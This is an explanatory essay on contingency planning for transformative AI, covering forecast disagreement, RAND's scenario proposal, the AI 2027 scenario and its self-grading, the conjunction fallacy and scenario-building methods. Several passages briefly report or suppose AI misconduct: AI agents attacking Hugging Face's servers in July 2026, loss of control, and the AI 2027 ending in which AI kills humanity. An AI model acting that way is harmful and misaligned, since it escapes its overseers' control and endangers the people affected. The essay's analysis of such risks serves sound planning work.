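# Contingency planning for transformative AI before its scenarios are widely debated

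## Planning for a future and predicting it

Contingency planning for transformative AI means deciding in advance what a government, a company or a research group will do if artificial intelligence develops in a particular way. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The planning discussed here begins while mainly specialists are discussing a scenario, before legislatures, governments and large news organisations do. Its methods come from defence, civil protection and public health, where officials routinely prepare for events they do not expect in any given year.

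A household fire plan shows how planning differs from prediction. A family can agree on two ways out of the house and a meeting place at the gate without predicting a fire. The parents may think a fire is very unlikely, and they are probably right. They plan anyway because a fire could start in ways everyone understands, would do great harm, and would leave no time for discussion.

Futures researchers commonly sort futures into four kinds. A *possible* future is anything the laws of nature allow, such as a meteorite hitting a house. A *plausible* future has a mechanism that people understand, such as a fire started by a pan of oil left on the stove. The *probable* future is another year without a fire. The *preferred* future is the one the family wants, perhaps a house with new wiring. A fire plan prepares for a plausible future without claiming that it is probable, so a neighbour who says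 the house will probably not burn down is not contradicting the plan.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A *forecast* is an estimate of how likely an event is, or when it will happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that many expert predictions were too vague to check. He therefore tied each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waited, as Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Harford adds that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die.

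A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. Detail makes a scenario useful but also less likely to come true as written. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he defended the story's detail, arguing that specific hypotheses are worth having even if any particular one is unlikely.

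A *contingency plan* is a prior decision about who will do what, with which powers and resources, if a given event happens. It is most useful under *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. AI fits that description well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) had incentives to persuade one another about threats to human survival. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, notes that the two groups still disagreed widely about AI after months of debate.

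*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on society, and either could come without the other. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a totalitarian state that uses AI well short of the highest levels of AGI to defeat its rivals and stay in power.

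The two ideas also differ in timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (April 2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. (Language models drafted most of the report, under the direction and review of its human authors.) On this account, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

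### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest long-range figures from its standing panel. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates several times during the year, first in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and most recently in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines the predictions of about 1,800 people on its best-known AI questions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus question, includes part of that question's definition.

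| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | It happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely | 2050 (median expert); 2047 (median superforecaster) |
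| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | "Automated Coder": an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Not clearly settled until August | Mid-2028 (median of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
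| Metaculus, 2026 | One software system meets a list of tests, among them a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine | None | Early 2030s |

The dates in the last column answer different questions, so averaging them would be a mistake. The panel's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who held both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent and would reach even odds only between 2050 and 2065. The AI Futures dates assume that development proceeds at full speed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admitted in August that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting what would happen or what could happen at full speed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) chose the second in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A government that slowed development would therefore delay the milestone without proving the forecast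 wrong.

The Metaculus figure is imprecise for another reason. Sarma and colleagues put the site's median forecast for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020, and note that its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. One copy of the site's question list from July shows November 2030 and another shows October 2032, so the evidence supports nothing more exact than "early 2030s".

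The wording of a question alone can change an estimate by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reviewed by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

People still disagree after they define their terms. In the autumn METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues were very surprised, since even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They said they had published in haste and warned that their modelling might contain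 errors.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a prominent sceptic of such extrapolations, examines how AI performs on real work inside AI companies. He calculates that models reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, give figures more than thirty times as long. This most weakens forecasts based on task length, a method in which AI Futures had itself found "huge weaknesses" by August. Against AI Futures' November argument, Naam cites economists who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. If spending explains most of the acceleration, the case for a runaway process in 2027 is considerably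 weaker.

Other forecasts fall between these positions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi gives somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. The outlet did not give Legg's definition of AGI, so his figure is hard to compare with the others.

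Forecasters' past accuracy gives planners limited guidance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In one case of underestimation, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability, but METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Accuracy on short-term questions is also weak evidence of accuracy about a one-off event decades away. AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date has yet proved right, and some older predictions have already failed. In a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI, cited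 by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past failures.

The forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, and by November his group expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. A ministry that had planned around any one of those dates would have had to rewrite its plans within the year.

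### RAND's proposal

Sarma and colleagues conclude that officials should prepare for a range of possible AI futures instead of waiting for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. Defence planners may disagree about the odds of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare responses anyway. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have grave consequences and require preparation, and they give special attention to those for which little preparation exists. Sarma and colleagues want American agencies to treat AI the same way and to include scenarios in which AGI arrives soon among their standard contingencies.

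Forecasts still have a role in contingency planning. The RAND paper rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. It also calls for forecasters to ask conditional questions, because an official can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a given policy would change it. Such questions are difficult. AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

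The analogy with defence has limits. Military planners have centuries of wars to study, and a Taiwan contingency involves a known strait and known forces, but even the list of AI contingencies is disputed. Planners would also still have to consider probabilities, because an agency with a fixed budget must decide which plausible futures to fund. The RAND paper acknowledges that preparing too much has downsides, as does preparing too little. It mostly assumes that present trends in AI will continue, but it treats another "AI winter", a long slump in research, as a real possibility, so following its advice would mean planning for a slump too.

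Unlike talk of a house fire, forecasts of AGI may also hasten what they predict, because they attract money and talent. A household has time to rehearse for a fire, but the RAND authors concede that if the shortest AGI forecasts are right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. They see this as a reason to start immediately with measures that work quickly. Zvi responds to the same uncertainty with a stricter test, by which a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

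### From nuclear war to AI

Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s, argued in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that refusing to study nuclear war would not prevent one. He warned that leaders who had never considered how such a war might begin, spread or stop would face a crisis with few options and little idea of their consequences. Kahn used invented scenarios to work through those questions, without claiming that any one of them would occur. Many readers found this repellent, and some thought that calm discussion of nuclear war made it more acceptable.

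In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell began using scenarios in business. National-security writers kept returning to Kahn's problem of how to act without reliable prediction. Sarma and colleagues place their work in this second tradition, citing Richard Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011) and a 2025 essay by Matan Chorev and Joel Predd, "America Should Assume the Worst About AI". AI researchers have also used scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, compared business as usual with AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. In RAND's own exercises in 2024, participants gave very different advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

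Kahn wrote about weapons that existed and whose physical effects governments had measured, whereas planners for transformative AI are preparing for systems that nobody has built yet. They therefore have to spend more of their effort showing that a scenario deserves attention at all.

### What "before mainstream debate" means now

The public starts debating different AI scenarios at different times. By late 2026 it was debating the loss of control over AI systems. In July, AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents. Some weeks later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 per cent. Harford calls "P(doom)", the shorthand for such estimates, "suddenly mainstream", and suggests the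 Hugging Face attack as one possible reason.

This kind of attention does not show how likely an outcome is. Harford also reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. He is more worried that people who fixate on one danger stop watching the others.

The use of AI to seize political power may be one of those others, but the evidence is thin. Before the events of 2026, Convergence Analysis observed that many discussions of existential risk from AI considered only systems that pursue their own goals and left out deliberate misuse, including the use of AI to lock in an oppressive regime. That observation is about specialists, and while it is reasonable to suspect that the public debate has the same gap, showing this would require comparing hearings, bills and news coverage for the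 two scenarios.

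## What makes a scenario credible

Officials who agree to prepare for several AI futures still have to choose which ones, because they cannot prepare for every future someone might imagine. A *credible scenario* is one that fits present evidence and in which every step has a known mechanism. A planner cannot responsibly dismiss such a scenario, even though, like a house fire, it may be unlikely.

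Judging whether a scenario is credible is different from estimating its probability, and for transformative AI it is often easier. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Convergence Analysis points out that transformative AI has no base rate, since there are no past cases of humanity safely coming through its arrival to count. A planner can still judge a scenario's credibility by asking how each step would come about.

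Neither vivid writing nor a famous author makes a scenario more credible. Four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. His errors included expecting American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. That record is a good reason to read Kokotajlo's next scenario closely, but it does not make up for a missing mechanism in the scenario.

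The same goes for eminent critics. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian article. Every scenario is fiction in the sense that its author made it up, so to show that one is not credible, a critic has to identify a step that could not happen.

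### The marks of credibility

Suppose a ministry receives a scenario in which a foreign intelligence service steals the files of a company's best AI model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack hospitals and power companies. The ministry can check five things about it without estimating any probability.

Planners can look for a mechanism behind each step of a scenario. Spies could get an AI model's files by bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw, and both methods are familiar. A scenario in which the model then "takes control of the grid" would need an explanation of which systems it used and why the operators could not disconnect them.

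The people in a scenario should also act on their incentives. An intelligence service that has stolen a valuable secret would usually rather exploit it quietly than reveal the theft by attacking hospitals, so the author needs to give a reason for the attack, such as a war. A credible scenario can include a blunder, but it becomes hard to believe if everyone has to blunder at once.

A scenario's fit with the evidence has to be rechecked as the evidence changes. In early 2025, readers had to assume a lot to believe a scenario in which AI agents attacked an outside company on their own initiative. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is now a precedent for that step.

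A scenario should state its assumptions so that a reader who rejects one can see which conclusions depend on it. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Finally, the author should name signs that would count against the scenario. Sceptics can do the same for their own forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls *AI 2027* "way off" and makes dated predictions of its own. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened beyond the hype-driven scares of 2025, and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. "Particularly scary" is too vague to settle an argument, but self-improvement could be checked if both sides first agreed how to measure it.

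Planners should reject a scenario without a mechanism. If a scenario has a mechanism but lacks stated assumptions or warning signs, its author can add them.

### Why added detail misleads

To show the mechanism at each step, an author has to add detail, and each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. Suppose a scenario has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent per step it would be about 53 per cent, and at 70 per cent about 12 per cent. A scenario may therefore be unlikely even when a reader is right to find every step convincing.

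Readers tend to judge a scenario more probable when it has more detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this error the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more likely, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

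The experiments closest to scenario planning involved causes and effects. The psychologists asked half of a group of 245 students to estimate the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked the other half to estimate the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

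Even professional forecasters can judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. A second group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

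Misunderstanding the question does not seem to explain all of these errors. Someone comparing two statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains why this cannot account for the Istanbul result. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". "Probable" also has looser everyday meanings, close to "believable", so Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment that left the word out. They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up on a die with four green faces and two red. One sequence was the same as another with an extra green added at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Even so, 65 per cent of those playing for real money picked the longer one.

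Statistical training helps. Only 36 per cent of graduate students with several statistics courses committed the fallacy about Linda when they rated the two statements on a scale. Specialist knowledge helped less. Physicians predicting a patient's symptoms made the error in 91 per cent of cases on average.

Another experiment suggests that the causal link itself persuades people. In it, 58 per cent of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the psychologists gave the age to a second, unrelated man instead, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Scenario writers are taught to supply causal links, and a good scenario consists mostly of them.

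Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they warned that using scenarios as the main way to judge probability "can be highly misleading". Planners can therefore use the full scenario to check the mechanism it describes, then ask people who have not read it how likely the outcome is.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

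Imagining many futures can distort judgement as badly as dwelling on one. Consultants claimed that scenario exercises cured overconfidence by making clients think of reasons they might be wrong. Philip Tetlock tested the effect of such exercises by having political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a summary by Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. Each path had become easier to picture, and the experts had raised its probability without lowering the others.

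The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that then did not happen. The most affected were "foxes" working on their own subject. Tetlock uses this name for experts who draw on many ideas and revise their views. LeCompte's review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that foxes consistently out-predicted "hedgehogs", who hold to one big theory. But hedgehogs were less affected by the scenario exercises because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities.

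These findings come from two topics, and in both the experts had raised the odds of dramatic changes that never happened. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise might have looked like foresight. The 158 per cent total would still have been an error, however, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. A planning team can easily catch this mistake by writing down its probabilities before and after reading any scenarios and checking that each list adds up to 100.

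### Many unlikely stories, one shared need

Preparing for detailed scenarios can still make sense, even though each is improbable and feels more probable than it is, because different scenarios may call for the same preparations. Suppose a ministry has ten scenarios, at most one of which can come true, and gives each a 3 per cent chance. If all ten would require officials to find out within hours what an AI system is doing and who can switch it off, the chance that they will need to do so is 30 per cent. That may well justify spending money on preparations that no single scenario would justify.

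Tversky and Kahneman observed that people judge an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A failure that could happen in ten ways gets too little attention until someone lists them. Tetlock's experiment suggests that the probabilities people then assign to each way tend to add up to too much.

The 30 per cent total is also correct only if the stories are mutually exclusive. The theft of a model and an escape by AI agents could both happen in one year, but planners can make such scenarios exclusive by asking which would happen first. If the ten stories were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 26 per cent, and if they were all versions of a single event, it could be as low as 3 per cent. The ministry's experts may also have set their estimates too high. If they exaggerated as much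 as Tetlock's experts did about Canada, the 30 per cent would fall to about 19.

The shared need must also be specific. Ten scenarios may all require "better coordination", but that is too vague to buy or test. Details still matter when they would change the preparation. A foreign ministry would prepare very differently for spies stealing a model than for criminals doing so, though the distinction may not matter to the engineer who has to shut the model down.

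### How *AI 2027* was made

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to describe the arrival of transformative AI in detail. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, and their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They drew on trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

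In the plot, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts a feedback loop by training AI systems that are especially good at AI research. Those systems help build better ones, which speed up the research further, until the company has AI far beyond human ability. In the "race" ending, the AI kills humanity by the middle of 2030. The authors write that they did not aim for any particular ending, and that after finishing this one they added a more hopeful "slowdown" branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

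*AI 2027* has several marks of a credible scenario. It explains how AI would speed up AI research, and it gives the companies and governments a familiar motive, the fear of losing to a rival. It was also written in sequence, so each period had to be derived from the one before. But this method produces a long chain of conditions, which makes the complete story far less likely than any part of it.

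AI 2027's weakest point at first was its date. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, 2027 was the team's single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying so in November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario appeared. Until then, readers could take the title as the date by which the team expected AGI.

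Since then the authors have moved their dates back and forth and changed their probability estimates a great deal, but the mechanism behind the forecasts has stayed the same. In February 2026, Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding was still in the early 2030s. Nine months later, he joined the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### The authors' own marks for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario, which they had co-written, with actual events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* expressed each numerical result as a pace, where 100 per cent meant that reality was moving as fast as the scenario and 50 per cent meant half as fast.

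| Measure | Prediction | Outcome, as the authors graded it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task that AI completes with 80% reliability | A central path from the authors' April 2025 model | 104% of that pace, but 66% of the pace on the graph they had published |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
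| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents sold as personal assistants | On sale by mid-2025, but not widely used | Correct |

In February the authors estimated that overall progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. A simple average of all 15 numerical predictions gave 75 per cent, and the median gave 84. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. At 65 per cent of the pace, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved to between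 mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July they thought progress was nearer 75 per cent of the scenario's pace.

The task-length row contains an embarrassing mistake. The graph the authors first shared did not show the central path of their own model. Anyone who used it to follow events would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, while the corrected path showed it slightly ahead. The authors disclosed both numbers.

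Some of their correct predictions were easy to make. They conceded that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. A reader commenting on the grading complained that they had predicted "frequently" updated models without defining the word. He had pictured daily or weekly retraining and would have given them a B or a B minus. The authors also graded their own work, which is a weakness, although they were candid about several failures.

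Other forecasters made similar errors. In a separate survey, they predicted that the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 would be 88 per cent, but it was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

### The critics and the replies

The most important dispute concerns the feedback loop. The whole plot depends on growth in "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's February score on this measure was just 17 per cent. One author, replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, said the score was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level, and much less because growth had been disappointing. The group explained that when it published the scenario, METR had not yet released its trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The group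 had assumed a larger benefit than the programmers were getting.

Their explanation is reasonable, but it shows how little evidence supported the central number. Even in early 2026, the other main source was a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this implied much less than a doubling of overall research speed, because researchers also have to wait for scarce computing power. A reader of their grading on the forum LessWrong made a related objection, that software engineering involves far more than finishing separate coding tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already partly accepted this, writing that AI was helping with coding but not as much with other parts of AI research.

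By November the loop, previously the scenario's worst result, had become the best evidence Lifland and colleagues had. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's estimate was highly uncertain, and it would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

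The result also depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If growth in spending explains most of it, as the economists cited by Naam believe, and AI accounts for only a fifth, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, and the loop exists but is weak. Published evidence does not yet settle which account is right, and the scenario's later chapters depend on this question more than any other.

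Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, argued that AI would need many more practical skills for dealing with the real world's complexity for events to unfold as they do in *AI 2027*. HotNews.ro also reports his view that enormous inertia will delay complete social change. This seems right about hospitals, courts and factories. The objection is weaker for the early part of the plot, which takes place inside one company whose staff are eager to use the new tools. It applies more strongly later, when AI systems have to build factories and acquire power in the physical world within a few years.

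Other critics doubt the forecasting model behind the dates. Its authors replaced it on 31 December 2025 with what they called a significantly improved version, and the AI Futures Project published a clarification of its changed forecasts four weeks later. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders also review influential AI forecasting models by challenging their assumptions, varying the inputs to see which ones drive the result, and comparing predictions with outcomes, as happens with climate models. Such a review should catch errors like the one in the published graph.

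### From early accuracy to the later steps

A scenario that has been roughly right for a year deserves more attention than it did at the start, but how much more depends on how likely the year's events were under rival scenarios. A correct prediction is weak evidence if the rivals made the same prediction. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a planner gives the *AI 2027* feedback loop a 20 per cent chance and slower, ordinary progress an 80 per cent chance. If the year's events had a 60 per cent chance under the feedback loop and a 50 per cent chance under ordinary progress, observing them should raise the planner's estimate for the feedback loop to only about 23 per cent. If they had just a 10 per cent chance under ordinary progress, the estimate should rise to 60 per cent.

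Many of the 2025 predictions were compatible with different views about when AI will match humans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about that date, because one of them thinks benchmarks reveal less about real ability. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. Accurate benchmark forecasts do not show which of them is right. A reliable measurement of AI speeding up its own development would be much more informative, because people sceptical of this feedback loop do not expect a large effect.

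Accurate early predictions cannot help readers judge which of the two endings of *AI 2027* is more likely. Both share the same opening, so a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would support the ending in which humanity dies as much as the one in which it survives. The endings differ in whether people slow down and whether they can make the AI's goals safe, and neither can be judged from revenue or test scores. As a LessWrong reader objected, no one can check the claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it has the goals its makers intended, until something goes seriously wrong.

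The scenario includes several measures to watch in 2026: the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. Even with these measures, the forecast was that it would still be hard by then to be highly confident whether the rapid climb would begin in 2027. A planner who waited for the early predictions to confirm the later ones would therefore have an answer at about the time the preparations were due. The later steps have to be judged now, by whether the mechanism behind each is plausible, and there is much less evidence for the steps concerning an AI's goals than for those concerning its coding skill.

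## How scenarios are found and built

*AI 2027* tells a single story, working forward from the present. A ministry that has to prepare for several futures must also find the others, including some that none of its staff would think of. It then has to cut them to a handful, because officials will not read thirty scenarios. Planners have methods for both steps, but an important scenario can be lost at either.

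### Scanning for weak signals

*Horizon scanning* is a regular search for weak signals, the small early signs of a change that has not yet appeared in official statistics or front-page news. The scanners agree on a subject, read widely about it in sources such as research papers, patents, trade magazines and online forums, and note anything that would matter if it grew. They then group their notes by theme and ask specialists which themes to keep watching.

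The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes a study by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems can use outside tools, and graded each by how much autonomy it gave the AI. Between December 2024 and July 2025, it saw a growing number of new finance interfaces that let AI systems transfer assets and make trades on their own, instead of only reading and analysing data. A finance ministry could start planning for runaway trading by AI based on this finding, without waiting for an accident.

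Scanners can find only what leaves a public trace, so they will miss most of what happens inside an AI company. They also collect many signals that later fade but look much like the important ones at the time. Once they have a good list of signals, planners still have to turn it into a description of a future.

### Critical uncertainties and the grid

Many teams build that description from *critical uncertainties*, the factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. They list everything that could shape the future, judge each item for importance and uncertainty, and keep those that rank high on both. They put important factors that seem settled into the background of every scenario. In all five futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for example, the best models keep improving for the next few years and a few companies stay at or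 near the front. An error in one of these shared assumptions would affect every scenario.

The simplest way to build scenarios is to combine two factors. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* combines the advance of AI with the development of workers' skills to produce four scenarios. Four are easy to keep in mind, but two factors leave out a great deal. A war or a change in who controls the technology can appear only as a detail within a scenario.

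*Morphological analysis* handles more factors. A team gives each factor a few possible values, lists every combination and removes any that are self-contradictory. Here is a small grid for 2030 with three yes-or-no factors, which give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures.

| Future | AI does most AI research | Anyone can download the best model | One developer is a year ahead of all others | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
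| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strike |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Keep |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Strike |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Keep |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Keep |
| 8 | No | No | No | Keep |

Futures 1 and 5 are incoherent because if anyone can download the best model, every rival has it too, so nobody can be a year ahead. If the leader kept a better model to itself, the best model would not be available to download. Future 7 stays because it does not contradict itself, though it may be unlikely. It is hard to see how a developer would get so far ahead without AI doing the research, but it might do so by buying up most of the world's supply of AI chips.

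The method finds combinations that nobody would have written as a story, but its results are only as good as the judgements about which combinations to rule out. When each factor has two possible values, ruling out one pairing of values from two factors always removes a quarter of the grid: two of the eight futures here, eight of 32 with five factors, and 128 of 512 with nine.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a set of five scenarios called *The future of AI* in July 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that it thought were fairly independent of one another. Each had a yes-or-no definition, which gave a grid of 512 combinations. One factor was whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement to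 restrict the most powerful models.

Some of the centre's reasons for ruling out combinations are open to dispute. It excluded an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in which AI never reaches the threefold speed-up, reasoning that without such gains AI would probably not become a national security priority. But one of the British scenarios of 2026 is similar: AI progress slows while cyberattacks between states escalate and conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of chips. The centre also treated misaligned AI as a less critical concern in futures without the threefold speed-up. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and four months later Lifland and colleagues still put the speed-up from AI at only 1.7. The attack does not refute the centre, which had said only that the risk was smaller in such futures, but planners should be cautious about dropping the problem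 from a quarter of the grid.

The centre made a third exclusion for reasons unrelated to coherence. It left out futures in which powerful *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, cause no large-scale misuse. It explained that it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number. Readers of the finished scenarios need to know why these futures are missing.

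### Asking experts, and working backwards

*Expert elicitation* means asking specialists for their judgments in a structured way. In the Delphi method, its classic form, experts answer separately, an organiser circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one senior person to sway the rest. The Centre for Future Generations borrowed parts of this method. Twenty experts sent written comments on drafts and debated them online, and specialists answered questions about their own fields, such as whether advanced AI could help someone develop biological weapons.

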